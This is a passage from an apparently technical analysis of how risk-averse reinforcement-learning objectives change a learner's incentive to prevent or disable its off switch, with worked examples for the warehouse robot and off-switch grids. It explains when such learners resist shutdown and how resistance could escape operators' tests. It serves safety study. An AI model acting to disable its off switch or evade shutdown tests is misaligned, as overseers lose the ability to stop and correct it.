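If there is an off switch, the adversary makes interruption as likely as it can. With $\alpha = 0.05$, it can raise a probability of 0.01 to 0.2. If the probability is at least 0.05, the adversary can make interruption certain, and the learner plans as if the operator will always press the button. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) contains a similar worked example without an off switch, in which $\alpha = 0.1$ and the adversary raises the probability of a bad branch from 0.1 to 1.

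The budget applies to the whole episode. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proved that the CVaR of a total cost equals the worst expected cost under an adversary who may alter the transition probabilities at every step, provided that the factors along any one path multiply to no more than $1/\alpha$. Suppose an interruption requires rain, which has probability 0.5, and then an operator in the yard, which has probability 0.02. The overall probability is 0.01. With a budget of 20, the adversary can spend a factor of 2 on making rain certain and the remaining factor of 10 on raising the operator's presence to 0.2. The result is 0.2, the same as before. (A nested risk measure renews the budget at every step, so the weight can build up over an episode.)

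Godbout and colleagues turned this result into a training method in which a second learner plays the adversary and receives the negative of the first learner's reward. If the environment included an off switch, this second learner would have an incentive to press it more often.

Action overrides complicate this picture. Godbout and Durand consider only deterministic policies, to separate randomness in the environment from randomness in the policy. Although the operator causes an override, it appears to the learner as a random change of action. An adversary that can alter only the environment's transitions, like the one in the training game, cannot raise the probability of an override above its ordinary value $p$. But when CVaR is computed directly from the return, a low return belongs to the tail whether it came from bad luck in the environment or from a forced action.

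### The warehouse robot, one job at a time

Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for working indoors and 1 for working outdoors, or 0 if it is shut down. Let each episode be one job, and let $p$ be the probability of a shutdown outdoors.

The risk-neutral robot values the outdoor job at $1 - p$ and stays inside once $p$ exceeds 0.4. The CVaR robot values it at $1 - p/\alpha$ when $p$ is below $\alpha$, and at 0 otherwise. It stays inside once $p$ exceeds $0.4\alpha$, which is 0.08 for $\alpha = 0.2$ and 0.02 for $\alpha = 0.05$.

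At the original $p = 0.5$, the risk-neutral robot already stays inside, so tail focus enlarges an existing incentive to avoid interruption. The risk-neutral robot would go out if the reward for indoor work were below 0.5, whereas for any $\alpha$ up to 0.5 the CVaR robot would stay inside for any positive reward. The two robots choose differently when interruptions are less common. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the risk-neutral robot goes out and the CVaR robot stays in for any shutdown probability between 2% and 40%.

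Leike and colleagues' off-switch grid gives a similar comparison for tampering. Suppose the learner can finish in six steps for a return of 44, an interrupted episode returns −100, and the detour to the disabling button loses 4 points. (The 44 and the 4 are round figures for illustration.) An interruption therefore loses 144 points, so a risk-neutral learner gains by pressing the button once the interruption probability exceeds 4/144, or one in 36. For a CVaR learner with $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is one in 720. The published grid interrupts the learner half the time, so both learners would press the button. Testing whether CVaR makes a difference would require much rarer interruptions.

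These figures depend heavily on what counts as an episode. With $p = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the CVaR robot refuses to go out when an episode is a single outdoor job. If an episode is instead 100 outdoor jobs, each with an independent 10% risk of a shutdown, the average episode contains 10 shutdowns and the worst 5% of episodes average about 16.6. The CVaR of going out is then about 83, compared with 60 for sorting boxes all day, so the robot goes out. Most of the extra weight on shutdowns disappears because good and bad luck partly cancel out over 100 jobs.

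This assumes the shutdowns are independent. If it rains all day on one day in ten, and the operator shuts the robot down on every trip that day, a tenth of the episodes return 0. The CVaR of going out is then 0 again, however many jobs the day contains. Real interruptions probably come in clusters (bad weather, a nervous operator, a site inspection), so a tail-focused objective would still give them much of the weight.

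### Other ways of stressing bad outcomes

CVaR is one way to emphasize bad outcomes, and the alternatives weight the same interruption quite differently. Let $X$ be the loss, which is $L$ with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise.

Value-at-risk does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond the edge of the tail are. A learner that maximises it would give up nothing to prevent an interruption with probability $p$ below $\alpha$, but would give up as much as the full $L$ once $p$ reaches $\alpha$. As $p$ grows, the value-at-risk weight jumps from 0 to 1, while the CVaR weight rises linearly until it reaches 1. *Distributionally Robust Insurance under Bregman-Wasserstein Divergence* (2026) sets out the same contrast for insurance losses.

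A designer can also mix CVaR with the mean. In *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Théate and Ernst (2022) choose actions by a weighted average of the expected return and a tail measure. They give 0% to 10% as the usual size of the tail, so a pure CVaR objective would multiply the weight of a rare interruption by at least 10. With equal weights and a 5% tail, an interruption would lower the objective by $0.5\,pL + 0.5\min(1, p/0.05)L$.

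The *entropic risk measure* replaces the sharp edge of the tail with an exponential curve. For a cost $X$, *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) defines it as

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta X}\right].$$

In the entropic risk measure, a coefficient $\beta$ near 0 gives the ordinary expectation, and a larger one gives more weight to large losses. Planning researchers like this measure because it has a policy that remains optimal for every later part of the task, which *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) explains is not generally true of other risk measures. If an interruption has probability $p = 0.01$ and causes a loss of $L = 1$, then with $\beta = 5$ the expectation of $e^{\beta \times \text{loss}}$ is $0.99 + 0.01 \times 148.4 = 2.474$. Its logarithm is 0.906, and dividing by 5 gives a risk of 0.18.

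One drawback of the entropic measure is that it depends on the scale of the rewards, as *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) points out. In the example above, the learner would give up reward worth as much as 18% of the loss to avoid the risk of interruption. Multiplying all rewards by 10 without changing $\beta$ would raise this to 91%, and dividing them by 10 would lower it to 1.3%. People often rescale rewards to make training more stable, and a risk-neutral or CVaR learner would choose the same policy afterwards. With an entropic objective, rescaling could change whether the learner has enough reason to disable its off switch.

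To avoid this dependence, *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* uses the *entropic value-at-risk*, or EVaR. For a loss $X$, it is the smallest value of $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta X}]/\alpha\right)$ over all positive $\beta$. At $\alpha = 0.05$ and $p = 0.01$, EVaR is 0.77, reached when $\beta$ is about 5.8. This is almost four times the CVaR for this rare loss, although the paper calls EVaR a good approximation to value-at-risk and CVaR.

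The worst-case objective gives full weight to any possible outcome, however unlikely. The table shows the most reward each learner would give up to rule out an interruption with $L = 1$.

| Objective | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Value-at-risk, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 0 | 1 |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.20$ | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 0.20 | 1 |
| Half mean, half CVaR at 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.55 |
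| Entropic, $\beta = 5$ | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| EVaR, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 0.77 | 1 |
| Worst case | 1 | 1 |

We can therefore infer little about how strongly a learner would resist its off switch from the fact that it is risk-averse. At $p = 0.01$, the possibility of interruption lowers the values of the risk-averse objectives in the table by amounts ranging from zero to the entire loss.

### When interrupted episodes are not the worst ones

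So far, every interrupted episode has had a lower return than every uninterrupted one. CVaR gives interruptions extra weight only if their returns fall in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, and often they don't.

Suppose a task takes ten steps with a reward of −1 per step, and the operator ends the episode after three steps with probability 0.1. A full episode returns −10 and an interrupted one returns −3. The mean is $0.9 \times (-10) + 0.1 \times (-3) = -9.3$, so a risk-neutral learner benefits slightly from the off switch and would accept a loss of up to 0.7 points per episode to keep it working. The CVaR at 0.05 is −10, the same as with no switch, because interrupted episodes have the higher return and none of them fall in the worst 5%.

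This learner is indifferent to the switch only while interruptions leave the tail unchanged. Raising their probability from 0.1 to 0.9 would not change its CVaR, because uninterrupted episodes would still fill the worst 5%. But if the learner could shut itself down for certain after three steps, its CVaR would rise from −10 to −3, a gain of 7, compared with 6.3 for the risk-neutral learner. An experimenter who varied the interruption rate only between 0 and 90% would see no reaction from the CVaR learner and might wrongly conclude that it would never seek shutdown.

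Other kinds of failure can also keep interruptions out of the tail. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step in episodes of 100 steps. A flat battery leaves it with 20 points in 5% of episodes, and the operator stops it after step 95 in another 10%. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the tail consists entirely of the flat-battery episodes, so the CVaR is 20. Preventing the interruptions would raise the mean by 0.5 but leave the CVaR unchanged.

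If the operator instead stops the robot after step 10, the interrupted episodes return 10 points and make up the whole tail. Preventing them would raise the CVaR from 10 to 20, because the episodes with flat batteries would be back in the tail. Each interruption loses 90 points, but preventing all of them is worth only 10 points to the learner. It would be worth 9 to a risk-neutral learner, so the two incentives are now almost the same size.

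The earlier formula is therefore an upper limit. A CVaR learner never gains more than $\min(1, p/\alpha)L$ by preventing a loss of fixed size $L$, however the rest of the return varies. This is because the adversary has to choose one set of factors for the whole return. That set can do no more damage through interruptions than a set chosen only to maximize that damage, and the same is true of the rest of the return. A robot with many unrelated ways to fail might thus have less incentive to avoid interruption than a reliable robot, because interruptions make up more of the tail as engineers remove other failures.

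### Reward offsets and survival bonuses

In the ten-step task, each step gave a reward of -1. Suppose a programmer adds 2 points to every step, so that each step earns 1. A full episode now returns 10 and an interrupted one returns 3. The mean is 9.3, so the risk-neutral learner would give up 0.7 points to prevent interruption, whereas before it would have given up 0.7 to keep it. The CVaR at 0.05 is 3, so the CVaR learner would give up 7 points to prevent interruption, whereas before it would have given up none.

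The job is the same in both versions. Adding a constant to the return of every episode would not change these incentives, but adding it to every *step* favours longer episodes, so it changes the incentives whenever an interruption shortens an episode. The risk-neutral learner's incentive reverses direction but stays the same size. The CVaR learner's incentive changes unevenly because CVaR gives a rare bad outcome up to $1/\alpha$ times its normal weight and a rare good outcome no weight.

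A *survival bonus*, a small reward for every step the learner keeps going, is a common example of such an offset. It helps teach a simulated robot to stay upright, but it also increases the reward lost at every switch-off if the learner counts no reward afterward.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved an extreme form of this effect for an idealised agent that knows its environment and maximises expected reward. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations, and show that the agent treats it exactly like a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. If all rewards are zero or positive and some action has positive value, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one exists. Shifting the reward range from between 0 and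 1 to between −1 and 0 is enough to switch the agent from avoiding death to seeking it.

Suppose an agent maximizes CVaR instead of expected reward in a single choice. If all the returns from staying alive are negative, the agent still prefers death, which has a value of 0, because the average of the worst returns is also negative. If the returns are never negative, CVaR can weaken the motive for self-preservation when the chance of getting 0 is large enough. For example, if the alternative to death gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ is 0, the same as death, so the agent has no preference.

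Martin and colleagues also studied AIXI, an idealised agent that has to learn what its environment is like. AIXI's estimate of the chance that it will die on the path it is following tends to 0, whatever the true chance, because it only collects evidence of having survived. If the estimated $p$ is 0, then $p/\alpha$ is 0 for every $\alpha$. Ordinary training does not produce this error, because the training program keeps the data from interrupted episodes and then starts new ones.

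The same sign effect has caused practical problems in *imitation learning*, where a program infers rewards from an expert's demonstrations. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) noted that popular methods assigned a reward of 0 after the end of an episode by default. One common formula for the inferred reward is never negative, so it acts as a hidden survival bonus. In the paper's example, the expert takes two steps to a goal, for inferred rewards of about 0.3 and 0.477. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's route returns 0.77. A route that steps back once before continuing to the goal returns 1.06, so the learner gains by delaying success. Another common formula is always negative and encourages the learner to end the episode early.

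*DERAIL* (2020), a set of tests for such methods, isolates the problem in two small tasks. In both, the learner can move between two states until time runs out or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so the best policy is to stay as long as possible in the first task and leave at once in the second. A method biased towards either behaviour will do well on one task and fail on the other. An off-switch experiment would also benefit from testing both kinds of reward, because a learner that leaves the switch alone when every step loses a point may disable it when every step earns one.

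Kostrikov and colleagues corrected the bias by also learning a reward for the state after an episode ends. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that this works poorly when an episode can end in several ways and only some of them count as success. A robot with an off switch has this problem, because delivering the box and being switched off both end its episode, and a single value for the end state cannot be right for both.

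The effect of a survival bonus also depends on whether an interruption shortens the episode. In the grid by Leike and colleagues, an interruption makes the episode longer. Adding 1 point per step would cancel the penalty for each step, so an interrupted episode would return 0 and a finished one 50, reducing the loss from interruption from 144 to 50. When the switch ends the episode, the bonus increases that loss instead.

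### Early and late interruptions

A robot that earns a steady reward loses less the later the operator stops it. If a trip earns 1 point per step for 100 steps, a robot interrupted after step 95 loses 5 points, or about 1.9 after discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$. Such a small loss may well fall within the ordinary variation of the return and not push it into the tail.

When most of the reward comes at the end, a late interruption can lower the return more than an early one. Suppose each of ten steps carries a penalty of 1 point and the last one also brings a reward of 50. A full episode returns 40. If the operator ends it after two steps, it returns −2, and after eight steps it returns −8, because the robot has taken more penalties without receiving the final reward.

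Suppose the operator interrupts 5% of episodes after step 2 and another 5% after step 8, and $\alpha = 0.05$. The late interruptions fill the whole tail, so preventing them alone raises the CVaR from −8 to −2, while preventing only the early ones leaves it at −8. A risk-neutral learner would gain almost as much expected return from preventing the early interruptions (2.1) as from preventing the late ones (2.4). If the reward were instead a steady 1 per step with no final prize, the CVaR learner would prioritize preventing the early interruptions, because they would return 2 and fill the tail. The late ones would return 8 and have no weight in the CVaR.

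A CVaR learner may resist the off switch only at certain stages of a task. If the final reward is large, the learner has the most to gain by resisting just before it finishes, and an operator who tested the switch only at the start of each task could miss the resistance.

### Interruptions more frequent than the tail

Once $p$ exceeds $\alpha$, the adversary can already make interruption certain, so changes in $p$ don't affect CVaR as long as $p$ stays above $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a robot that reduces its interruptions from 50% of episodes to 10% gains nothing in CVaR, since interrupted episodes still fill the tail. A risk-neutral robot would gain $0.4L$ from the same reduction. The CVaR robot gains $0.2L$ by going from 10% to 4%, and the remaining $0.8L$ by going from 4% to zero.

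This affects which kind of avoidance the objective favours. Driving more carefully around people might reduce interruptions from 50% to 10%, whereas disabling the switch reduces them to zero. The risk-neutral objective gives careful driving most of the available credit, $0.4L$ out of $0.5L$. The CVaR objective gives it none and gives disabling the switch the full $L$. For a designer who hopes the robot will learn to behave so well that nobody needs to stop it, this may be the most worrying result of the whole calculation. (It also leaves a learning rule that improves the policy in small steps without any signal to follow.)

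A tail-focused objective can also fail to reward ordinary work done well. Suppose $p = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and an interrupted trip returns 0. A robot that earns 1 on every other trip has a CVaR of 0, and so does one that does the job badly and earns 0.3. The objective scores them equally as long as interruptions fill the tail. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* addresses a related problem in the planning method of Chow and colleagues. That method guards against the worst case in situations that the adversary has made impossible, and the later work shows that this is needlessly cautious. It instead maximises expected return in those situations while keeping the overall CVaR at its best value. The robot would then do its uninterrupted work properly, but it would still give up just as much to prevent interruption.

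A mixed objective like that of Théate and Ernst gives at least some credit for partial improvement, because the mean responds to every change in $p$. With equal weights, reducing interruptions from 50% to 10% is worth $0.2L$. Disabling the switch would still be worth $0.75L$, more than the $0.5L$ it is worth to a risk-neutral learner. All these amounts assume that the attempt at prevention is certain to work, and one that might fail is worth less.

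## Whether Q-learning still ignores interruptions when it is risk-averse

The weights calculated so far are properties of objectives, and they affect a learner's behaviour only if its update rule includes them in its value estimates. If the operator shuts the warehouse robot down on 10% of its outdoor jobs, a robot that maximised the CVaR of its actual returns at $\alpha = 0.05$ would stay inside, but an ordinary Q-learner that logs the shutdown as an action override would still go out.

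The proof behind that behaviour uses expectations throughout, so it isn't obvious that a risk-averse Q-learner would go out too. The learner does go out if it applies its risk measure one step at a time. With static CVaR, it goes out only if it calculates one extra number from its own estimates rather than from its record of past returns.

### Replacing the expectation

The argument needs a risk measure with two properties, which *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Tobia and colleagues, 2013) takes as axioms. Let $\rho$ assign a single value to a random outcome $X$. It is *monotone* if $\rho(X) \le \rho(Y)$ whenever $X$ is never greater than $Y$. It is *translation-equivariant* if adding a constant $c$ to every outcome adds $c$ to the value, i.e. $\rho(X + c) = \rho(X) + c$. The expectation, value-at-risk, CVaR, the entropic measure and the worst case all have both properties.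 Mean minus variance is not monotone. An even chance of 0 or 10 has mean 5 and variance 25, so its value is −20, which is lower than the value of a certain 0 even though the outcome is never below 0.

Now put $\rho$ where Q-learning has an expectation:

$$(H_\rho Q)(s,a) = \rho_{s,a}\Big( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \Big).$$

The subscript means that $\rho$ uses the probabilities of the reward $r$ and next state $s'$ after action $a$ is carried out in state $s$. The rest of the argument is derived here from these axioms and the override assumption, and does not come from a published theorem.

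Take two tables $Q$ and $Q'$ whose entries differ by at most $d$. The best next entry then also differs by at most $d$, whatever the next state, so

$$\rho_{s,a}\Big( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \Big) \le \rho_{s,a}\Big( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q'(s',a') + \gamma d \Big) = \rho_{s,a}\Big( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q'(s',a') \Big) + \gamma d.$$

The inequality follows from monotonicity, and the equality from translation equivariance. Swapping the tables gives the same bound in the other direction, so applying $H_\rho$ shrinks the largest difference between them to at most $\gamma d$. Repeatedly applying $H_\rho$ therefore converges to the same fixed point from any starting table.

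$H_\rho$ contains neither the interruption policy nor the probability $\theta$ of obeying it, so its fixed point is the same whether the operator never overrides the learner or almost always does. Risk neutrality simplified the original proof, but the result doesn't depend on it. The same reasoning covers the wider class of modifications that Langlois and Everitt study, because their function $P_A$ for the action carried out does not appear in $H_\rho$ either.

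In Orseau and Armstrong's two-state environment, no reward or transition is random, so $\rho$ changes nothing and the risk-averse Q-learner keeps moving to $s_2$, where the operator stops it.

Risk aversion makes Sarsa more sensitive to interruption. Suppose Sarsa applies CVaR at level 0.05 to $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action actually carried out. In $s_2$, the forced action is worth at most 1 and a free choice at most 2. For $\theta$ up to 0.05, the forced action makes up a fraction $\theta/0.05$ of the tail, so moving to $s_2$ is worth at most $2 - 0.5\,\theta/0.05$. This falls below 1.8, the value of staying in $s_1$ forever, once $\theta$ exceeds 0.02. For ordinary Sarsa, the same bound gives a threshold of 0.4.

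This twentyfold change comes from putting the forced action inside the risk measure. Shen and colleagues instead define the value of a policy by averaging over its random choices of action and applying $\rho$ only to rewards and next states. A Sarsa rule that followed their definition would keep the threshold at 0.4. Two risk-averse versions of Sarsa could therefore react very differently to the operator.

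Ignoring overrides also has a drawback, as the whisky grid showed. Someone who makes a robot risk-averse to keep it away from ledges would probably want it to allow for a worn motor that sometimes turns it the wrong way. Risk-averse Q-learning won't do this if the program logs each wrong turn as the action taken.

### From a fixed point to a learning rule

Orseau and Armstrong measure optimality by expected return, so a risk-averse learner can fail their definition even if nobody interrupts it. The definition needs a different value function. Let $V_\rho^\pi$ be the value of policy $\pi$ when $\rho$ replaces the expectation at each step, and let $\pi_\rho^*$ be the policy that maximizes it. If the learner's estimates converge to the fixed point of $H_\rho$ and its exploration fades, it ends up choosing the same actions as $\pi_\rho^*$. The gap between $V_\rho^{\pi_\rho^*}$ and $V_\rho^{\pi}$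 then goes to 0 after any history, so the learner is safely interruptible when value is risk-adjusted.

The convergence condition is the harder one. A learner sees only one next state after each action. Ordinary Q-learning can work from single samples because their running average converges to the expectation, but averaging them does not give the CVaR.

Shen and colleagues solve this for a family of measures called *utility-based shortfall*. Choose an increasing function $u$ and an acceptance level $x_0$. The value $\rho(X)$ is the largest $m$ for which the average of $u(X - m)$ is at least $x_0$. This leads to the update

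$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\Big[ u\Big( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \Big) - x_0 \Big],$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The expression inside $u$ is the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between the target and the current estimate. An entry stops drifting when the average of $u$ over these errors equals $x_0$, which is exactly the condition that defines $\rho$. Shen and colleagues proved that the rule converges. As *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates the theorem, $u$ has to be continuous and strictly increasing, with a slope that stays between two positive constants.

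One-step CVaR is not in this family. Delage (2025) explains why in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making*, using the concept of *elicitability*. A measure is elicitable if it is the one number that minimises some average penalty, as the mean minimises average squared error, and a learner can approach such a number by making small corrections from single samples. A measure is *coherent* if it is monotone and translation-equivariant, scales with the size of the outcome and never penalises spreading a risk. Bellini and Bignozzi (2015) showed that the only measures that are both elicitable and coherent are expectiles. CVaR is coherent but is not an expectile, so it isn't elicitable.

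A learner can get around this by also storing the threshold $b$ from the CVaR formula for each state and action. If it adjusts $b$ using the same targets, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, overrides don't affect $b$ either. The learner can also draw several next states for each update. *Reinforcement Learning With Markov Risk Measures And Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczynski and Zhang, 2026) builds risk measures from such mini-batches and proves a bound on how much worse than the best policy its Q-learning method performs during training. The bound contains the factor $N^H$, where $N$ is the batch size and $H$ the number of steps. With two samples per batch and 20 steps, this factor is about a million.

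Overrides don't change the limit of the estimates, but a risk-averse learner may need far more training to get near it. Under the schedule $\theta = 1 - 1/\sqrt{n(s)}$, if the operator wants to intervene every time the learner visits a state, the learner will have made its own choice there only about 200 times in 10,000 visits. Even if it chose the same action all 200 times, a 5% tail would contain only about ten of those choices.

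### Worst-case and asymmetric updates

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a version of Q-learning that minimises the worst possible total discounted cost. Tosatto (2018), in *Risk Aware RL*, writes its update in terms of rewards:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \min\Big\{ Q(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \Big\}.$$

This learner's value estimates can only fall, so its table has to start with high values. Overriding its action in the next state doesn't change the maximum over next actions, so it ignores the override, as the other learners do.

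However, it is very sensitive to mistakes in the data. Suppose the program mistakenly records one shutdown as a terminal state. The target for the preceding action is then $r$ alone, and if that is below the current estimate, the estimate drops to $r$ and never recovers. In ordinary Q-learning, one such error among 10,000 correct samples would move the average by a ten-thousandth of the difference.

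Mihatsch and Neuneier's *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2002) calls the worst-case criterion too restrictive for most purposes. Their alternative multiplies the temporal-difference error by $1 - \kappa$ when it is positive and by $1 + \kappa$ when it is negative. With $\kappa = 0$ this is ordinary Q-learning. As $\kappa$ approaches 1, the learner updates its estimates almost only when outcomes are worse than predicted.

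To compare this with CVaR, suppose the target is usually $W$ but falls to $W - L$ with probability $p$. The estimate settles where the weighted upward and downward corrections balance, which is below $W$ by

$$\frac{(1+\kappa)\,p}{(1-\kappa)(1-p) + (1+\kappa)\,p}\,L.$$

For $p = 0.01$ and $\kappa = 0.9$ this comes to $0.16L$, close to the $0.20L$ that CVaR gives at $\alpha = 0.05$. A real hazard in the environment produces such a fall, but an override never does, because the target uses the value of the best next action.

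Delage's expectile Q-learning uses the same asymmetric correction under another name. An expectile at level $\tau = 0.5$ is the mean, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the worst case. Matching the two formulas gives $\tau = (1+\kappa)/2$, so $\kappa = 0.9$ corresponds to an expectile at level 0.95. Delage states that the tabular version converges under the usual conditions on learning rates and visits. He and his colleagues also use the rule with neural networks, by changing the error term in DDPG. DDPG is a method for continuous actions that trains one network to choose actions and another to evaluate them. Its target uses the next action that the current policy would choose, rather than the one carried out, so overrides should not enter the target, just as they do not enter it in Safe Sarsa.

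Exponential utility gives a sharper asymmetry. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Agents for Trading Markets* (2021) writes the shortfall update with $u(x) = -e^{\beta x}$, where $\beta$ is negative and $x_0 = -1$. At $\beta = -1$, an outcome 3 better than expected raises the estimate by 0.95 times the learning rate, while an outcome 3 worse lowers it by 19 times the learning rate. The slope of this function has no positive lower bound over all possible errors, so the basic convergence theorem does not cover it directly. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* relaxes the conditions to include it.

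### When the interruption belongs to the environment

All of this assumes that the interruption overrides the learner's action. If the switch ends the episode, or the program logs the action the learner intended, the interruption becomes a possible outcome of an action. It is then included in $\rho_{s,a}$, and the learner takes it into account at every step.

Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each with a 0.001 chance of an interruption that reduces the return by $L$ whenever it comes. The chance of at least one interruption is $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or about 0.095. A learner that applies CVaR at level 0.05 to each step plans as if the chance per step were 0.02, which makes the chance over the episode $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 0.87. To rule out interruption, a risk-neutral Q-learner would give up $0.095L$ of return, while this learner would give up $0.87L$. A learner using Mihatsch and Neuneier's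 rule with $\kappa = 0.9$ would give up $0.85L$.

Static CVaR gives interruption even more weight. The overall chance of 0.095 is more than $\alpha$, so interrupted episodes fill the whole tail and the learner would give up the full $L$ to avoid interruption. As long as the loss is fixed and nothing else varies, nested CVaR never gives more weight than static CVaR to an interruption that can come at any one of many steps, because multiplying the chance at each step by 20 multiplies the chance of at least one interruption by less than 20. This is a little surprising, since researchers often describe nested CVaR as the more cautious of the two.

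Nested CVaR is more risk-averse when a bad outcome requires several unlucky steps in a row. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example in which a loss of 5 lies at the end of four successive branches, each with probability 0.1, so its probability from the start is one in 10,000. At $\alpha = 0.1$, nested CVaR treats each branch as certain, so the agent accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid the loss of 5.

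An off switch can have this structure if the operator presses it only after three warning lights have come on, each with a 5% chance of following the last. The true probability of interruption is then 0.000125. At $\alpha = 0.05$, static CVaR gives the interruption a weight of 0.0025, while nested CVaR treats it as certain. Requiring several confirmations before a shutdown would therefore make shutdowns rarer without reducing this learner's incentive to prevent them.

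### Static CVaR and the return budget

Static CVaR has no operator like $H_\rho$ over states and actions alone, because the best action can depend on what has already happened. In a simpler version of Gagne and Dayan's example, moving right from state A gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to state B. In B, the agent can choose between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

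From A, at $\alpha = 0.1$, the worst 10% of episodes are exactly those that reach B. Planning to take the gamble in B therefore has a CVaR equal to the gamble's mean, 0.7, while planning to take the certain 0 has a CVaR of 0. But if the agent recalculates at the same $\alpha$ once it reaches B, the gamble has a CVaR of −2 and the agent abandons its plan. This change of plan is called *time inconsistency*. To maximise the CVaR of the whole episode, the agent has to remember in B that it is already in the worst 10% of episodes and should now maximise its mean return.

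The threshold formula for CVaR suggests what to remember. For a fixed $b$, maximising $b - \mathbb{E}[(b - Z)^+]/\alpha$ means minimising the expected shortfall below $b$, and that is an ordinary expectation. The learner adds to its state a *return budget* $w$, the amount it still needs in order to reach $b$. The budget starts at $b$ and becomes $(w - r)/\gamma$ after each reward. (This construction goes back to work by Bäuerle and Ott in 2011.) If $U(s,w,a)$ is the smallest expected shortfall after taking action $a$, then

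$$U(s,w,a) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\Big[ \min_{a'} U\Big(s', \frac{w-r}{\gamma}, a'\Big) \Big],$$

and at the end of an episode the shortfall is $w$ if $w$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

This equation also uses the best next action and contains no interruption policy. By the same reasoning as before, a Q-learner that solves it for any fixed $b$ will ignore overrides, but it must try every action at every combination of state and budget. In practice, a programmer would have to round the budgets to a grid.

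Whether overrides affect $b$ depends on how the learner chooses it. The learner can compute $b$ from its own table, as the value that maximises $b - \min_a U(s_0,b,a)/\alpha$ in the starting state $s_0$. Overrides don't affect the table, so they don't affect this $b$. The learner could also estimate $b$ as the value-at-risk of its recent returns, which seems natural because the value-at-risk is one of the best choices of $b$. But those returns include the interrupted episodes, so overrides can affect this estimate.

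In the off-switch grid, with the round figures used earlier and no discounting, the direct route returns 44, the detour to the disabling button returns 40, and an interrupted episode returns −100. If the learner computes $b$ from the table, the best value is 44. The direct route has no shortfall and the detour has a shortfall of 4, so the learner leaves the button alone. If half the episodes are interrupted and the learner instead sets $b$ to the 5% quantile of its actual returns, $b$ is −100. No episode in this grid can return less than that, so every policy has a shortfall of 0, and the learner has no reason to prefer the direct route to the detour or even to reach the goal.

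This leak removes the learner's reason not to disable its switch, though it doesn't reward the learner for doing so. It also makes the learned policy depend on how often the operator interrupted, which safe interruptibility forbids.

Even with a correct $b$, a temporary override can change what the learner does next. The learner loses reward during the pause, so it resumes with more of its budget left to earn. Gagne and Dayan show the effect of such a setback in a small grid, where the reward is 3 for leaving on the right, −2 for leaving on the left and −15 for falling off the bottom. Moves to the right are more likely to slip downwards than moves to the left. At $\alpha = 0.18$, an agent that plans once for the whole episode heads right everywhere, even along the bottom row. If it had started in the bottom row, it would have headed left to leave.

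By the same logic, a static-CVaR robot may take more risks when it resumes after an operator pauses it. This doesn't violate the definition of safe interruptibility, because the robot still acts as if nobody will interrupt it again. But the extra risk-taking is awkward if the operator paused the robot because it was in danger.

Delage describes a related method that learns to optimise the value-at-risk of the whole return, with the risk level $\tau$ as the extra number in the state. Each update pairs the next state with a randomly drawn level and uses the best next action. While acting, the learner works out its current level from its table and the rewards so far in the episode, without needing a quantile of past episodes. With a finite set of levels, the estimates converge to an approximation of the right answer.

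### Acting on a learned distribution

Some learners that store distributions of returns, as Rainbow does, do not use the budget. They compute each action's CVaR at the same fixed $\alpha$ in every state and take the action with the highest result. Gagne and Dayan call this *fixed CVaR*. It is the approach that departs from its earlier plan in state B.

In the one-step version, the target is the distribution of $r + \gamma Z(s',a^*)$, where $a^*$ is the next action with the highest CVaR and $Z(s',a^*)$ is its stored return. An override in the next state does not change $a^*$, so the stored distributions describe returns without interruptions. If these distributions converge, their limits do not depend on $\theta$.

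The earlier proof cannot show that they settle, though. Suppose one action returns 0 for certain, and another returns 0 with probability 0.1 and 2 otherwise. At $\alpha = 0.1$ both have a CVaR of 0, so a tiny change in the estimates can switch the choice between them and move the mean return from 0 to 1.8. If an earlier state reaches this one with probability 0.1 and otherwise earns 2, its CVaR also jumps from 0 to 1.8. The proof requires an operator that shrinks differences between tables, and such an operator would not allow these jumps.

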